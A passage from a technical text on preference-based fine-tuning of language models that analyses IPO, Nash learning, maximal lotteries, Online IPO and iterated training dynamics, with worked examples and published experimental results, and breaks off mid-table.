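The percentile also gives τ a concrete meaning. Suppose that there are many responses, each of them rare, and that μ = π_ref. The percentile of a random draw from μ is then close to uniform between 0 and 1. IPO's optimal policy reweights each percentile u by exp(u/τ), so its average percentile is

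∫₀¹ u exp(u/τ) du / ∫₀¹ exp(u/τ) du = 1/(1 − exp(−1/τ)) − τ

This average is also the policy's win rate against μ. It is about 0.58 at τ = 1 and 0.90 at τ = 0.1. For small τ, the exponential term almost disappears, so the average is close to 1 − τ. A τ of about 0.05 therefore puts a typical answer at the 95th percentile of the reference model's answers.

The best of n independent draws from μ has an average percentile of n/(n + 1), so IPO at τ = 0.1 does as well on average as generating nine responses and keeping the best. The two policies are also about equally far from the reference, with KL divergences of 1.30 and 1.31.

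These figures assume that judges always agree. When they disagree, win rates are closer to one half and the same τ moves the policy less. Percentiles also rank answers without measuring how much better one is than another. An answer at the 90th percentile for a weak model may still be bad, and the difference between the 50th and 60th percentiles may matter to users a great deal or hardly at all.

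### What IPO guarantees for every sampling distribution

Chen and colleagues prove that IPO has some sensible properties for every μ, including two that they call pooling consistency. First, if two groups of annotators have different preference matrices but IPO gives the same optimal policy for both, it also gives that policy for any mixture of the matrices. Second, if two sampling distributions lead to the same policy for one preference matrix, any mixture of the distributions also leads to that policy.

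Another property is pairwise monotonicity. If P(i,j) rises, P(j,i) falls to match and no other pair changes, then the ratio π*(i)/π*(j) does not fall.

All of these follow from the formula for the optimal policy, which gives

log( π*(i)/π*(j) ) = log( π_ref(i)/π_ref(j) ) + (1/τ) Σ_k μ(k) ( P(i,k) − P(j,k) )

The sum is the difference in win rates, s(i) − s(j). It is linear in the preference matrix P for a fixed sampling distribution μ, and linear in μ for a fixed P. With π_ref and τ held constant, two policies are equal exactly when these differences are equal for every pair of responses. So if two preference matrices give the same differences, any mixture of them gives the same differences too, and therefore the same policy. The same is true of mixing two sampling distributions with P fixed.

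For monotonicity, raise P(i,j) by δ. This raises s(i) by μ(j)δ and lowers s(j) by μ(i)δ, so the odds of i against j increase by a factor of

exp( δ(μ(i) + μ(j))/τ )

With four equally likely responses and τ = 0.1, raising the preference for response i over response j from 60% to 70% multiplies the odds of i against j under IPO's optimal policy by about 1.65. It also raises the odds of i, and lowers the odds of j, against each of the other two responses.

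The published proof of pooling consistency has a gap, because it uses ratios of win rates where it should use differences. It relies on the claim that if two sampling distributions give the same policy, the ratio s(i)/s(j) must be the same for both. The two-response example with unanimous judges is a counterexample. Moving μ from an even split to 90% on the better response raises the ratio from 3 to 11, but doesn't change the difference in win rates, and so doesn't change the policy. The argument from differences repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

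Pooling two sampling distributions differs slightly from merging two datasets, because a mixed μ produces some pairs with one response from each source, and merged datasets have no such pairs. The conclusion still holds for merged datasets because a policy that minimises the loss on each one also minimises their combined loss.

These guarantees usefully describe how the policy responds to changes in its inputs, but they don't ensure that a Condorcet winner ranks first. Whether it does can depend on μ.

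### When some people care more than others

A win rate counts how many people prefer a response, but not how much they care. Suppose that 60% of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons. But A's average value is only 0.6, while B's is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, IPO's optimal policy favours A, giving it a probability of about 73%. This lowers the average value from 0.77 under the reference to about 0.69, and reducing τ lowers it further.

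Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues develop this objection in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), building on work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. They argue that a single policy for a varied population should maximise average reward across types of user, and note that IPO maximises a Borda score instead.

In one example, one type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type has the opposite preferences, valuing short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. A third type values medium at 1 and the others at 0. If the types are equally common, long and short each have an average value of about 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But medium has the highest win rate, because users who strongly dislike one of the extremes find medium an acceptable second choice.

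How much this matters depends on how noisy people's choices are. Shirali and colleagues assume that each user follows Bradley–Terry. With a uniform μ, medium's win rate is then 0.502 and the others' is 0.499, so at τ = 0.1 IPO's optimal policy gives medium a probability of 34%, about the same as μ does. If users always picked the summary they valued more, and split evenly when indifferent, medium's win rate would be 0.611 and the others' 0.444, and the policy would give medium about 73%.

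Shirali and colleagues also find a conflict of this kind in survey data. They used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated from the answers how much Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning valued each option. The option with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each group, and a different option had the highest average value. This is weaker evidence than the summary example because the values come from a fitted model, and because the options are statements about a person's own plans, so it isn't clear what it would mean to choose one for everybody.

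### What anonymous comparisons can reveal

Defenders of win rates can reply that preference data don't determine average value. In the example above, A wins 60% of comparisons but B has the higher average value. Now suppose that the 60% who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. A still wins 60% of comparisons, but now it has the higher average value, 0.6 against 0.04. Both populations produce the same preference matrix, so no method that uses only the matrix can pick the response with the higher average value in both.

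Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved a result of this kind for people who always choose the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended it to noisy choices. They showed that when there are at least two responses and two types of user, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the ranking by average value under any continuous model of how values determine choices.

This argument is a good defence of IPO against other methods that use the same data, because DPO, RLHF and methods that compare the policy with itself also lack the missing information. However, it does little to justify collecting only that data.

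Just recording which labels came from the same person helps show how much preferences differ between people. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and each person judges the pair twice. If 60% of people always choose A, both labels favour A 60% of the time. If everybody chooses A with probability 0.6 each time, both labels favour A only 36% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much the difference in reward varies between people, then adjust DPO's loss to allow for it.

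With labels from every type of user on every pair, they can recover the policy that maximises average reward, minus the usual penalty. But they prove that, with more than three types, any loss of the kind they consider must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to recover this policy. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and three simulated types of user, this approach raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The simulated users differed only in the length of text they liked, so the gain with real people could be quite different.

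Even linked labels show how strongly people prefer a response only if their choices are noisy. If people always choose the response they value more, asking them again shows who prefers B but not how much they care. Measuring that would take another kind of question, such as a rating or a choice that involves a trade-off.

The reply also understates how much information the comparisons contain. When people's choices are noisy, they tend to be less consistent about small differences than about large ones, so the win rate reflects some information about the strength of their preferences. In the original example, A can win overall only if the 60% who slightly prefer it choose it more than about 83% of the time. In the retest experiment described earlier, people repeated a slight preference 58.6% of the time, which is the consistency we would expect from someone who picks their favourite about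 71% of the time. At that rate, B would win. An experiment with ten participants can't settle the matter, but A's win does depend on people choosing very reliably when they hardly care about the difference.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, turn this idea into a worst-case bound on the ratio between the highest average value of any candidate and the average value of the candidate that a voting rule picks. Without noise, this ratio can be arbitrarily large for the Borda rule. For example, if 51% of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and B at 1, A wins although B's average value is about 96 times as high.

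With noise, the ratio is bounded. Alipour and Goyal assume that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers i to j with probability σ(k(u(i) − u(j))), where u is the value that the person places on a response and k measures how reliable choices are. For a very large number of voters, the ratio under Borda is then at most

k (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

however many candidates there are. At k = 1, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and the winner has at least 46% of the best possible average value. At k = 5, the person is right 99.3% of the time and the guarantee drops to about 20%. More reliable judges therefore weaken the guarantee, because their choices carry less information about intensity.

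The bound requires the noise in every annotator's choices to depend on value in the same way. Real annotators may be certain about a trivial matter like a spelling mistake and unsure about an important one like whether medical advice is correct. Alipour and Goyal's version of Borda also gives every candidate equal weight and picks a single winner, which corresponds to IPO with a uniform μ, a uniform reference and τ close to zero. Their bound does not cover a sampling distribution that concentrates on a few kinds of response.

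## The case for comparing against the policy itself

A policy can beat the sampling distribution and still lose to another policy. In the earlier five-voter example, a model that always answers red wins 63% of comparisons against an even mix of the three colours, but it loses three times out of five to a model that always answers blue. Munos and colleagues therefore replace the fixed opponent and look for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any opponent, including those that didn't generate the data.

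### The preference game

The probability that policy π beats policy π' is the average of the preference matrix over their responses:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ_i Σ_j π(i) π'(j) P(i,j)

In the preference game, two players each choose a policy. The first receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives P(π' ≻ π). These payoffs always sum to one, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Munos and colleagues want the policy with the best worst case:

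π* = the π that maximises min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The highest win rate a policy can guarantee against every opponent is exactly 1/2. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent can always copy it, and two copies of the same policy each win half the time. Some policy does guarantee 1/2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference who commits to a policy first, as long as policies can be random. So if the opponent could hold every policy below 1/2 by moving second, it could also guarantee itself more than 1/2 by moving first, which is impossible because its policy could be copied too.

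There is always a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When both players use it, neither gains by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium, called the preference equilibrium.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. For the five voters, this means always answering blue. In the cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, the equilibrium gives each colour a probability of one third. Any other policy would lose to the colour that beats its most probable colour.

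Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than maximising a reward does. In their example, three types of people choose among three responses. The first type always prefers y2 to y1, the second always prefers y1 to y3, and the third always prefers y3 to y2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first type makes up 30.3% of people and the others 34.8% each, a Bradley–Terry reward is slightly higher for y1, so a policy that maximises it gives only y1. The equilibrium gives y1 and y2 about 35% each and y3 about 30%. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to y2, while the equilibrium changes smoothly with the population.

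The sudden switch comes from maximising the reward without a penalty. With a uniform reference, a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, IPO gives the three responses probabilities of about 36%, 31% and 33%. The equilibrium also spreads its probability only when no response beats all the others. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the only alternative, the equilibrium without a penalty puts all its probability on the first response.

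### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had studied this equilibrium for decades before anyone applied it to language models. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trace it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, where it appears as the maximal lottery, a voting rule that returns a probability for each candidate. The rule starts from the margins

M(i,j) = (voters who prefer i to j) − (voters who prefer j to i)

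and chooses the probabilities π for which Σ_i Σ_j π(i) π'(j) M(i,j) is at least zero for every alternative π'. With n voters who each have a strict ranking, M(i,j) = n(2P(i,j) − 1). The condition is therefore the same as P(π ≻ π') ≥ 1/2.

The connection lets results about voting carry over. Maximal lotteries always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, and adding near-copies of a candidate does not distort the result. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for ranking candidates meets a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the choice between two candidates should not depend on how people rank a third. Allowing the rule to use chance avoids this impossibility, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to meet a version of Arrow's conditions.

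Halpern and colleagues add that Nash learning, the general name for training towards this equilibrium, achieves optimal welfare guarantees. An optimal guarantee can still be weak, because the preference matrix doesn't include how strongly people hold their preferences.

### Drawing both responses from the current policy

The preference game and IPO turn out to be closely related. Add the KL penalty for both players, so that the first player's payoff becomes

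P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

If the opponent π' is fixed at μ, the last term is a constant and the rest is IPO's objective. IPO therefore finds the best reply to μ in this regularised game. Munos and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, where the policy is the best reply to itself.

Calandriello and colleagues reach the same policy by changing where IPO's data comes from. Their method, Online IPO, keeps the IPO loss but draws both responses from the policy being trained. After each update, the model writes new responses and a judge compares them. The gradient calculation leaves out how changing the policy would change which responses it draws.

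The stationary condition follows from the formula for IPO's optimal policy, with μ replaced by π:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π)/τ )

Here P(y ≻ π) is the win rate of y against the policy itself. Since π appears on both sides, the formula no longer gives π directly. A policy satisfies the formula when training would leave it unchanged, and the only such policy is the regularised equilibrium.

Calandriello and colleagues state this as Proposition 4.1, where they describe the equilibrium as the minimiser of the Online IPO objective. "Stationary point" would be more exact, because the loss function itself changes whenever the policy does.

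Their Proposition 4.2 concerns the path as well as the destination. It equates the expected gradient of the Online IPO loss with the update in self-play, where a policy climbs its payoff in the regularised game against a frozen copy of itself. To see why, write v(i) = log(π(i)/π_ref(i)) again. For a fixed i, averaging the error in the loss over opponents and labels gives

v(i) − P(i ≻ π)/τ + a constant

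The other response in the pair contributes the same expression, since it comes from the same policy. The constants drop out because probabilities must sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π(i) under π is zero. A step down the loss therefore moves the policy in the direction

E[ ∇ log π(i) ( P(i ≻ π) − τ v(i) ) ], where i comes from π

which is also the gradient of the self-play payoff. The two gradients differ in length by a constant factor proportional to 1/τ, which amounts to a different learning rate.

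Calandriello and colleagues show that, when there are two responses, online DPO's stationary policy matches the regularised equilibrium only if people are evenly split between them. If Bradley–Terry holds, the ordinary RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO, as well as the optimum of offline DPO.

### Mixing in the reference

The opponent can also be a blend of a fixed opponent and a copy of the policy. There is a long-standing reason to want such a blend. In many standard methods for learning a game like this, the current policy keeps circling the equilibrium and only the average of all past policies converges, but storing every past version of a large language model is impractical. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, an algorithm whose latest policy converges in the idealised setting where each response has its own adjustable probability. Its opponent is a geometric mixture,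 proportional to π(i)^(1−b) π_ref(i)^b, where b is the weight on the reference.

Calandriello and colleagues combine this mixture with the IPO loss and call the result IPO-MD. Both responses come from the mixture. At b = 0 the method is Online IPO, and at b = 1 it is ordinary IPO with μ = π_ref. For values in between, its stationary policy satisfies

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) exp( P(i ≻ mixture)/τ )

Raising both sides to the power 1 − b and multiplying by π_ref(i)^b turns the left side into the mixture and the right side into π_ref(i) exp((1 − b) P(i ≻ mixture)/τ). The mixture is therefore the equilibrium of a regularised game in which τ/(1 − b) replaces τ, which makes the penalty a third stronger when b = 0.25.

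A language model can't sample from this mixture exactly, because normalising it would require summing over all possible responses. Calandriello and colleagues instead mix the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

### The summarisation experiments

Calandriello and colleagues tested these methods on summarization. They started with a 770-million-parameter model they had already fine-tuned for the task. During training, the policy generated two summaries of each article. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on 92,820 comparisons of summaries, estimated the probability that the first summary was better, and the loss weighted the two possible labels by their estimated probabilities.

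They compared six online methods: Online IPO, IPO-MD, online DPO, Nash-MD-PG (the version of Nash-MD for neural networks), SLiC (whose loss falls to zero once the preferred response is far enough ahead) and ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model. They chose settings for each method and trained it with three random seeds. They then compared every seed of one method with every seed of another on 2,000 articles, using PaLM 2, a large language model from Google, as the final judge. The table shows how often the method in each row won.

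| | vs reinforcement learning | vs Nash-MD-PG | vs DPO | vs SLiC | vs IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 79.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 59.4% | – |

Standard deviations across pairs of seeds ranged from 0.4 to 3.8 percentage points, so Online IPO and IPO-MD were indistinguishable and both were clearly ahead of the rest.

The large lead over reinforcement learning is partly due to how Calandriello and colleagues chose the settings. They picked the reinforcement learning model by its performance after 10,000 steps, but for the other methods they searched through up to 30,000 steps for the version that did best against that model.

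These results are good evidence for the IPO loss in online training, but weaker evidence about the choice of opponent. All six methods trained on fresh responses, so the table has no fixed-μ version of IPO for comparison. Nash-MD-PG has the same stationary policy as IPO-MD when they use the same τ and b, yet it lost to IPO-MD 61% of the time. The difference must come from training or from the chosen settings. One possible cause is that the IPO loss updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, while Nash-MD-PG updates only one, which can make its gradient noisier.

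Calandriello and colleagues also infer that their two methods are closer to a Nash optimum because those methods beat the others. But a Nash equilibrium requires a policy to hold up against every policy, which is a stronger condition than beating five trained models. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence comes from one task and one small model.

### The reference remains

The regularised equilibrium does not depend on μ, but it does depend on π_ref. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. If the reference gives A 80% and the others 10% each, the regularised equilibrium at τ = 1 gives A, B and C about 79%, 8% and 12%. At τ = 0.1, it gives them about 47%, 12% and 41%. C, which beats A, gains the most, but the reference still strongly influences the result.

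With only two responses, the choice of opponent does not affect the optimum, so Online IPO and ordinary IPO share the same optimal policy. In the earlier example, where every judge prefers y1 but the reference gives it only 10% probability, both methods raise that to about 15% at τ = 1, whereas the maximal lottery would give y1 every time.

This qualifies a recent claim by Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who propose the Online IPO loss in *EGGROLL-IPO* on the grounds that it targets the maximal lottery. They want the people a model serves to help train it by contributing computing power, queries and preferences, which is hard with standard training because the participating computers must exchange large amounts of data. They build on EGGROLL, an evolution strategy, which tries out small random changes to a model and keeps a blend of the ones that score well. Each participant has to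 send back only one number, and they propose using the Online IPO loss as that number.

Lamerton and colleagues report that this loss did better than scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1 in three controlled experiments, which covered cyclic preferences, irrelevant alternatives and convergence for whole sequences. They held the optimiser fixed, so the improvement came from the score. But with a non-zero τ, Online IPO targets the regularised equilibrium, which approaches the maximal lottery only as τ shrinks (assuming the reference covers every response and the lottery is unique).

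They also describe the simple ±1 score as a route to Borda. This holds if the opponents come from a fixed distribution, because the average score is then twice the win rate minus one. If the opponents come from the current policy, the same average is the payoff in unregularised self-play, so the objective depends on the source of the opponents as well as the formula for the loss.

Online training needs a preference judgment for every new pair, and Calandriello and colleagues got theirs from a model trained on a fixed dataset, so the original data can still influence training. Munos and colleagues argue that such a preference model essentially does not depend on which responses people compared, since it takes both responses as input and estimates P(i,j) directly. A Bradley–Terry reward does depend on that selection when the preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Their argument works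 for pairs that the data covers well, but the preference model has to extrapolate on unfamiliar responses.

### When each round runs to the end

The stationary condition doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues study a version in which developers collect preferences, solve IPO exactly, deploy the result and start again. Both the sampling distribution and the reference can follow the policy. In round t, the sampling distribution is

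μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0

where π_0 is a fixed source of responses and λ is the share that comes from the current policy. The reference is proportional to π_t(i)^α π_ref(i)^(1−α). At α = 0 it never changes, and at α = 1 each new policy becomes the next reference. Putting both into the formula for IPO's optimum gives the update

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α π_ref(i)^(1−α) exp( P(i ≻ μ_t)/τ )

With α = 0 and λ = 1, a policy that this update leaves unchanged satisfies the stationary condition for Online IPO. However, repeated updates may never converge to such a policy. For example, suppose the same cycle has majorities of 80%, the reference is uniform, τ = 0.1, and the starting policy nearly always answers A. C beats A, so the next policy answers C 95% of the time. B beats C, so the one after that answers B 93% of the time. The third update returns to A, which the policy now answers 91% of the time.

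Whether the oscillation dies out depends on τ. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 13 guarantees convergence from any starting policy if

α + (λ/(2τ)) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

where P − 1/2 means subtracting 1/2 from every entry and the double bars denote the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The proof follows the logits from one round to the next. The part of the logits carried over from the old policy shrinks by the factor α. Turning logits into probabilities at most halves the length of a small change, and multiplying by P − 1/2 stretches it by at most the norm. If the total is below one, any two starting policies move closer together every round, so they must end up in the same place.

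For a three-way cycle with majorities of 1/2 + a, the norm is √3 a. Majorities of 0.8 give a = 0.3 and a norm of about 0.52. With full self-sampling and a fixed reference, the condition becomes 0.52/(2τ) < 1, or 1/τ < 3.85.

Proposition 12 looks at the other end. It takes the uniform policy, which is the equilibrium here, and asks what happens to a small disturbance. Near the uniform policy, a small change in logits becomes a change in probabilities one third as large. The matrix then turns the disturbance by 90 degrees around the cycle and stretches it by √3 a. When combined with the part carried over from the old policy, the size of the disturbance changes each round by a factor of

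√( α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) )

The equilibrium is unstable if this exceeds one. At α = 0, λ = 1 and a = 0.3, that happens when 0.3/(√3 τ) > 1, or τ below about 0.17. Convergence is certain when τ is above about 0.26. Between these two values, small disturbances die out, but the theorem does not cover policies that start far from the equilibrium.

If α = 1 and the policy supplies any of the samples, the factor is above one at every τ. This is a problem for anyone aiming at the maximal lottery, because replacing the reference every round removes the pull towards a fixed π_ref that keeps the regularised equilibrium away from the lottery, but also removes what keeps the process stable.

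Chen and colleagues give a simpler bound for any preferences among K responses. At α = 0 and λ = 1, it requires τ > (K − 1)/4, which is about 250 for a thousand responses. Measuring the distance between two policies as R, the largest difference in their log-odds for any pair of responses, gives a much better bound. One policy can then be turned into the other by moving at most R/4 of the probability between responses. This changes each win rate by at most R/4 and each difference between win rates by at most R/2, so every round multiplies R by at most α + λ/(2τ). With a fixed reference, full self-sampling therefore converges for every preference matrix of any size if τ is above 1/2.

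### Small steps

Online IPO as Calandriello and colleagues run it doesn't solve each round exactly. It takes a small gradient step and then draws new responses, so the opponent has hardly changed before the policy sees it again. An idealised version with step size η is

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^(1−ητ) π_ref(i)^(ητ) exp( η P(i ≻ π_t) )

This has the same stationary policy for every η, and η = 1/τ is the full solution. It also has the form of Chen and colleagues' update, with α = 1 − ητ and with η in place of 1/τ inside the exponential. Substituting these values into the factor from Proposition 12 shows that the equilibrium of the cycle is stable to small disturbances if

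η < 2τ / (τ² + a²/3)

For a = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the limit on η is 5 and the full solution corresponds to η = 10, so moving less than half of the way each round stops the oscillation from growing. At τ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.66 and the full solution is at η = 100, so the steps have to be much smaller.

The oscillation result therefore points to a risk in training for a long time on each batch before collecting new comparisons. It doesn't show that Online IPO with frequent sampling will cycle. Stability in this calculation also doesn't prove that a neural network will converge, because changing the probability of one response in a network also changes others.

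### Collapse onto one response

Repeated training can cause a different problem when preferences are orderly. Suppose there are only two responses, y1 and y2, 60% of people prefer y1, and the reference is uniform. One round of IPO at τ = 1 gives y1 a probability of 52.5%. If the resulting policy becomes the next reference, the second round multiplies the odds of y1 by the same factor. After 50 such rounds, y1 has a probability of over 99%, even though 40% of people prefer y2.

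Chen and colleagues' Theorem 14 extends this to strongly transitive preferences with any number of responses, provided that each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. At α = 1, the top response's probability approaches one. At α < 1 the fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can come as close to it as the settings allow. The reason is visible in the update. Any policy at which the process settles satisfies

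π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) exp( P(i ≻ μ)/(τ(1 − α)) )

where μ is the sampling distribution at that point. Letting the reference follow the policy is equivalent, in the long run, to reducing τ by a factor of 1 − α. In the two-response example, α = 0.9 turns τ = 1 into an effective 0.1 and gives y1 73%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent this concentration, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. That holds at α = 1. For α < 1, the settled policy contains π_ref undiluted, although π_ref has little effect if τ(1 − α) is small enough.

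Their explicit bound for α < 1 also contains the factor 1 − λ, because the proof uses the responses from π_0 to guarantee that the top response gains something every round. With full self-sampling, λ = 1, so this factor is zero and the bound is vacuous. The two-response example shows that concentration can still happen in this case, because its win-rate difference is the same for every μ.

Whether this collapse is a failure depends on the aim. If people prefer the top response to each alternative more than half the time, it is a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery also selects it every time. The collapse is therefore expected if the aim is for a Condorcet winner to prevail, but making the model's answers reflect a 60–40 split requires a penalty that stays in place or a different objective.

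### Simulations built from HelpSteer ratings

To see how common these patterns are outside constructed examples, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated 35,331 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took prompts with at least four responses and picked four at random, which gave 7,497 sets. For each pair in a set, they chose one of the five attributes at random and set P(i,j) to the logistic function of the difference in ratings, so a one-point advantage became a 73% preference. Since one pair might be compared on helpfulness and the next on verbosity, the preferences could form a cycle.

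This produced 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Chen and colleagues excluded the rest and ran their update on each remaining matrix for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy with a uniform reference. They trained no language model in these runs, and the update used the exact preference probabilities.

On the cyclic matrices, the policy's average variation over time increased with α and with λ/τ. At high settings, it also differed a lot between matrices, so a cycle does not always lead to a large oscillation. On the strongly transitive matrices, increasing either setting moved the entropy of the final policy towards zero, meaning that one response got almost all the probability. Chen and colleagues found the same patterns when they estimated the entries for two example matrices from only five simulated comparisons per pair.

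They report persistent oscillation on a cyclic matrix at α = 0.9 and λ/τ = 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. For that matrix, a small disturbance changes by a factor of at most about 0.91 each round, so the oscillation should fade. Their other example, at α = 0.45 and λ/τ = 8, does not have this problem.

Self-sampling also had a weaker effect than the theory suggests. Chen and colleagues list it among the causes of collapse in their discussion of Theorem 14, but when they varied λ separately, a larger share of samples from the current policy slightly raised the final entropy on strongly transitive matrices. This can happen because λ changes which opponents a response faces in the update but does not multiply the score, so more self-sampling need not push the policy harder towards the top response.

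Cycles made up only 1.6% of the 7,497 sets, but this figure is a poor estimate of how often real preferences are cyclic, because nobody compared the responses directly. The cycles come from switching attributes between pairs. A person choosing between two whole responses would weigh all five attributes at once, and different people would weigh them differently.

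## How the ranking changes with the sampled responses

Here, one response ranks above another if it has the higher win rate against the sampled responses, or equivalently the higher ratio π*(i)/π_ref(i). Online training replaces the sampled responses as it proceeds. Offline IPO keeps them fixed, but choosing different models to generate them can still change which response ranks first.

As the formula for the optimal policy showed, the difference in win rates between two responses i and k is linear in μ:

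s(i) − s(k) = Σ_j μ(j) [ P(i,j) − P(k,j) ]

Each bracket compares how i and k do against the same opponent j, so moving 1% of the samples from one opponent to another changes the difference by the same amount regardless of the other samples.

Response i ranks at least as high as k for every sampling distribution μ exactly when i does at least as well as k against every possible opponent. If it does, no bracket is negative. But if k does better against even one opponent, k ranks higher when μ produces that opponent almost every time.

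The opponents include i and k themselves. In both of those cases the bracket equals P(i,k) − 1/2, so the difference splits into two parts:

s(i) − s(k) = (μ(i) + μ(k)) (P(i,k) − 1/2) + Σ_{j ≠ i,k} μ(j) [ P(i,j) − P(k,j) ]

The first part is the direct comparison between i and k, weighted by the probability that a sample is i or k. A language model gives almost no probability to any two particular texts, so IPO ranks them almost entirely by their results against other responses. The direct comparison matters more if i and k are typical of two common kinds of answer, because many of the sampled responses are then rewordings of i or k.

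There is also a limit on how much a new data source can change the difference. The total variation distance between μ and another distribution μ' is half the sum of |μ(j) − μ'(j)|, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. The worst case moves all of that share from the opponent with the largest bracket to the opponent with the smallest. The difference in win rates therefore changes by at most

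(largest bracket − smallest bracket) × total variation distance

Suppose that 17 models contribute equally to a dataset and someone replaces one of them. At most 1/17 of the sampling probability moves, so each response's win rate changes by at most 1/17, and the difference between two win rates changes by at most 2/17, or about 0.12. Two responses whose win rates differed by more than that keep their order, whatever the new model writes. Their probabilities under the optimal policy can still change considerably, since at τ = 0.1 a change of 0.12 multiplies the odds between them by about 3.2.

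### The four responses with other weights

In the four-response matrix that Azar and colleagues used, y4 beats every rival 75% of the time and has the highest win rate under a uniform μ. It ranks at least as high as y2 and y3 under every μ, because it does at least as well as they do against all four opponents. But y4 does worse than y1 against y2, which y1 beats 99% of the time and y4 beats only 75% of the time. The difference between y4's win probability and y1's is 0.25 against y1, −0.24 against y2, 0.50 against y3 and 0.25 against y4.

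y1's win rate against μ rises as μ produces y2 more often. In the table, the samples that aren't y2 are split equally among the other three responses, and the reference policy is uniform.

| Share of samples that are y2 | Win rate of y1 | Win rate of y4 | π*(y1), τ = 0.1 | π*(y4), τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.498 | 0.688 | 12% | 78% |
| 50% | 0.662 | 0.708 | 37% | 58% |
| 70% | 0.793 | 0.725 | 65% | 33% |
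| 90% | 0.924 | 0.742 | 85% | 14% |

If y2 makes up a share m of the samples, y4's win rate exceeds y1's by (1 − m)/3 − 0.24m, which reaches zero at about m = 0.58. Above that, IPO favours y1, even though y4 beats y1 three times out of four. The preferences stay fixed as m increases, and y4's own win rate rises.

Under a uniform μ, y4 leads y1 by 0.19 and the bracketed terms span 0.74, so by the bound, at least 26% of the samples must change before y1 can overtake y4. Even replacing every y3 with a y2 leaves y4 ahead by 0.005.

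Near-copies can cause the same shift without anyone intending it. Suppose a dataset weights every distinct text equally and gains four rewordings of y2 that judges treat exactly like the original. Five of the eight texts are now versions of y2. The win rate of y1 becomes 0.744 and that of y4 becomes 0.719, so y1 ranks first. With only three rewordings, y4 would have stayed just ahead of y1.

Win rates depend on the total probability of a group of near-copies. If a model that gave y2 a probability of 25% now spreads the same 25% over a hundred rewordings, no win rate changes. Raising the group's total probability can distort the ranking, for instance by adding another model that writes in the same style. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that near-copies don't distort maximal lotteries in either case.

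### Which preferences keep their order

No choice of μ protects every Condorcet winner. Chen and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 4 by constructing, for any μ that gives every response some probability, three responses with

P(1,2) = P(1,3) = 1/2 + μ(3)/4 and P(2,3) = 1 − μ(3)/4

Response 1 beats both of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. But response 2 beats response 3 by much more than response 1 does, so its win rate against μ is higher than response 1's by μ(3)(1 − μ(3))/4. Under a uniform μ, response 1 wins 58.3% of the time against each rival and response 2 wins 91.7% of the time against response 3. The resulting win rates against μ are 0.556 for response 1 and 0.611 for response 2. Adding near-copies of response 3 extends the example to any larger number of responses, if μ(3) is replaced by the combined probability of response 3 and its near-copies.

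The construction fixes μ first and then finds a matrix on which μ fails. It doesn't show that a given μ fails on most matrices, or on any matrix that people's preferences actually produce.

IPO can rank a Condorcet winner anywhere except last. A Condorcet winner ties with itself and beats every other response, so its win rate is above one half for every μ that includes at least one other response. The average win rate under μ is exactly one half, so some other response must have a win rate below one half.

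Every position above last is possible, even if the majority preferences form a consistent order. The first part of Chen and colleagues' Proposition 6 proves this with a matrix of the following kind, shown here for four responses.

| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Response 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
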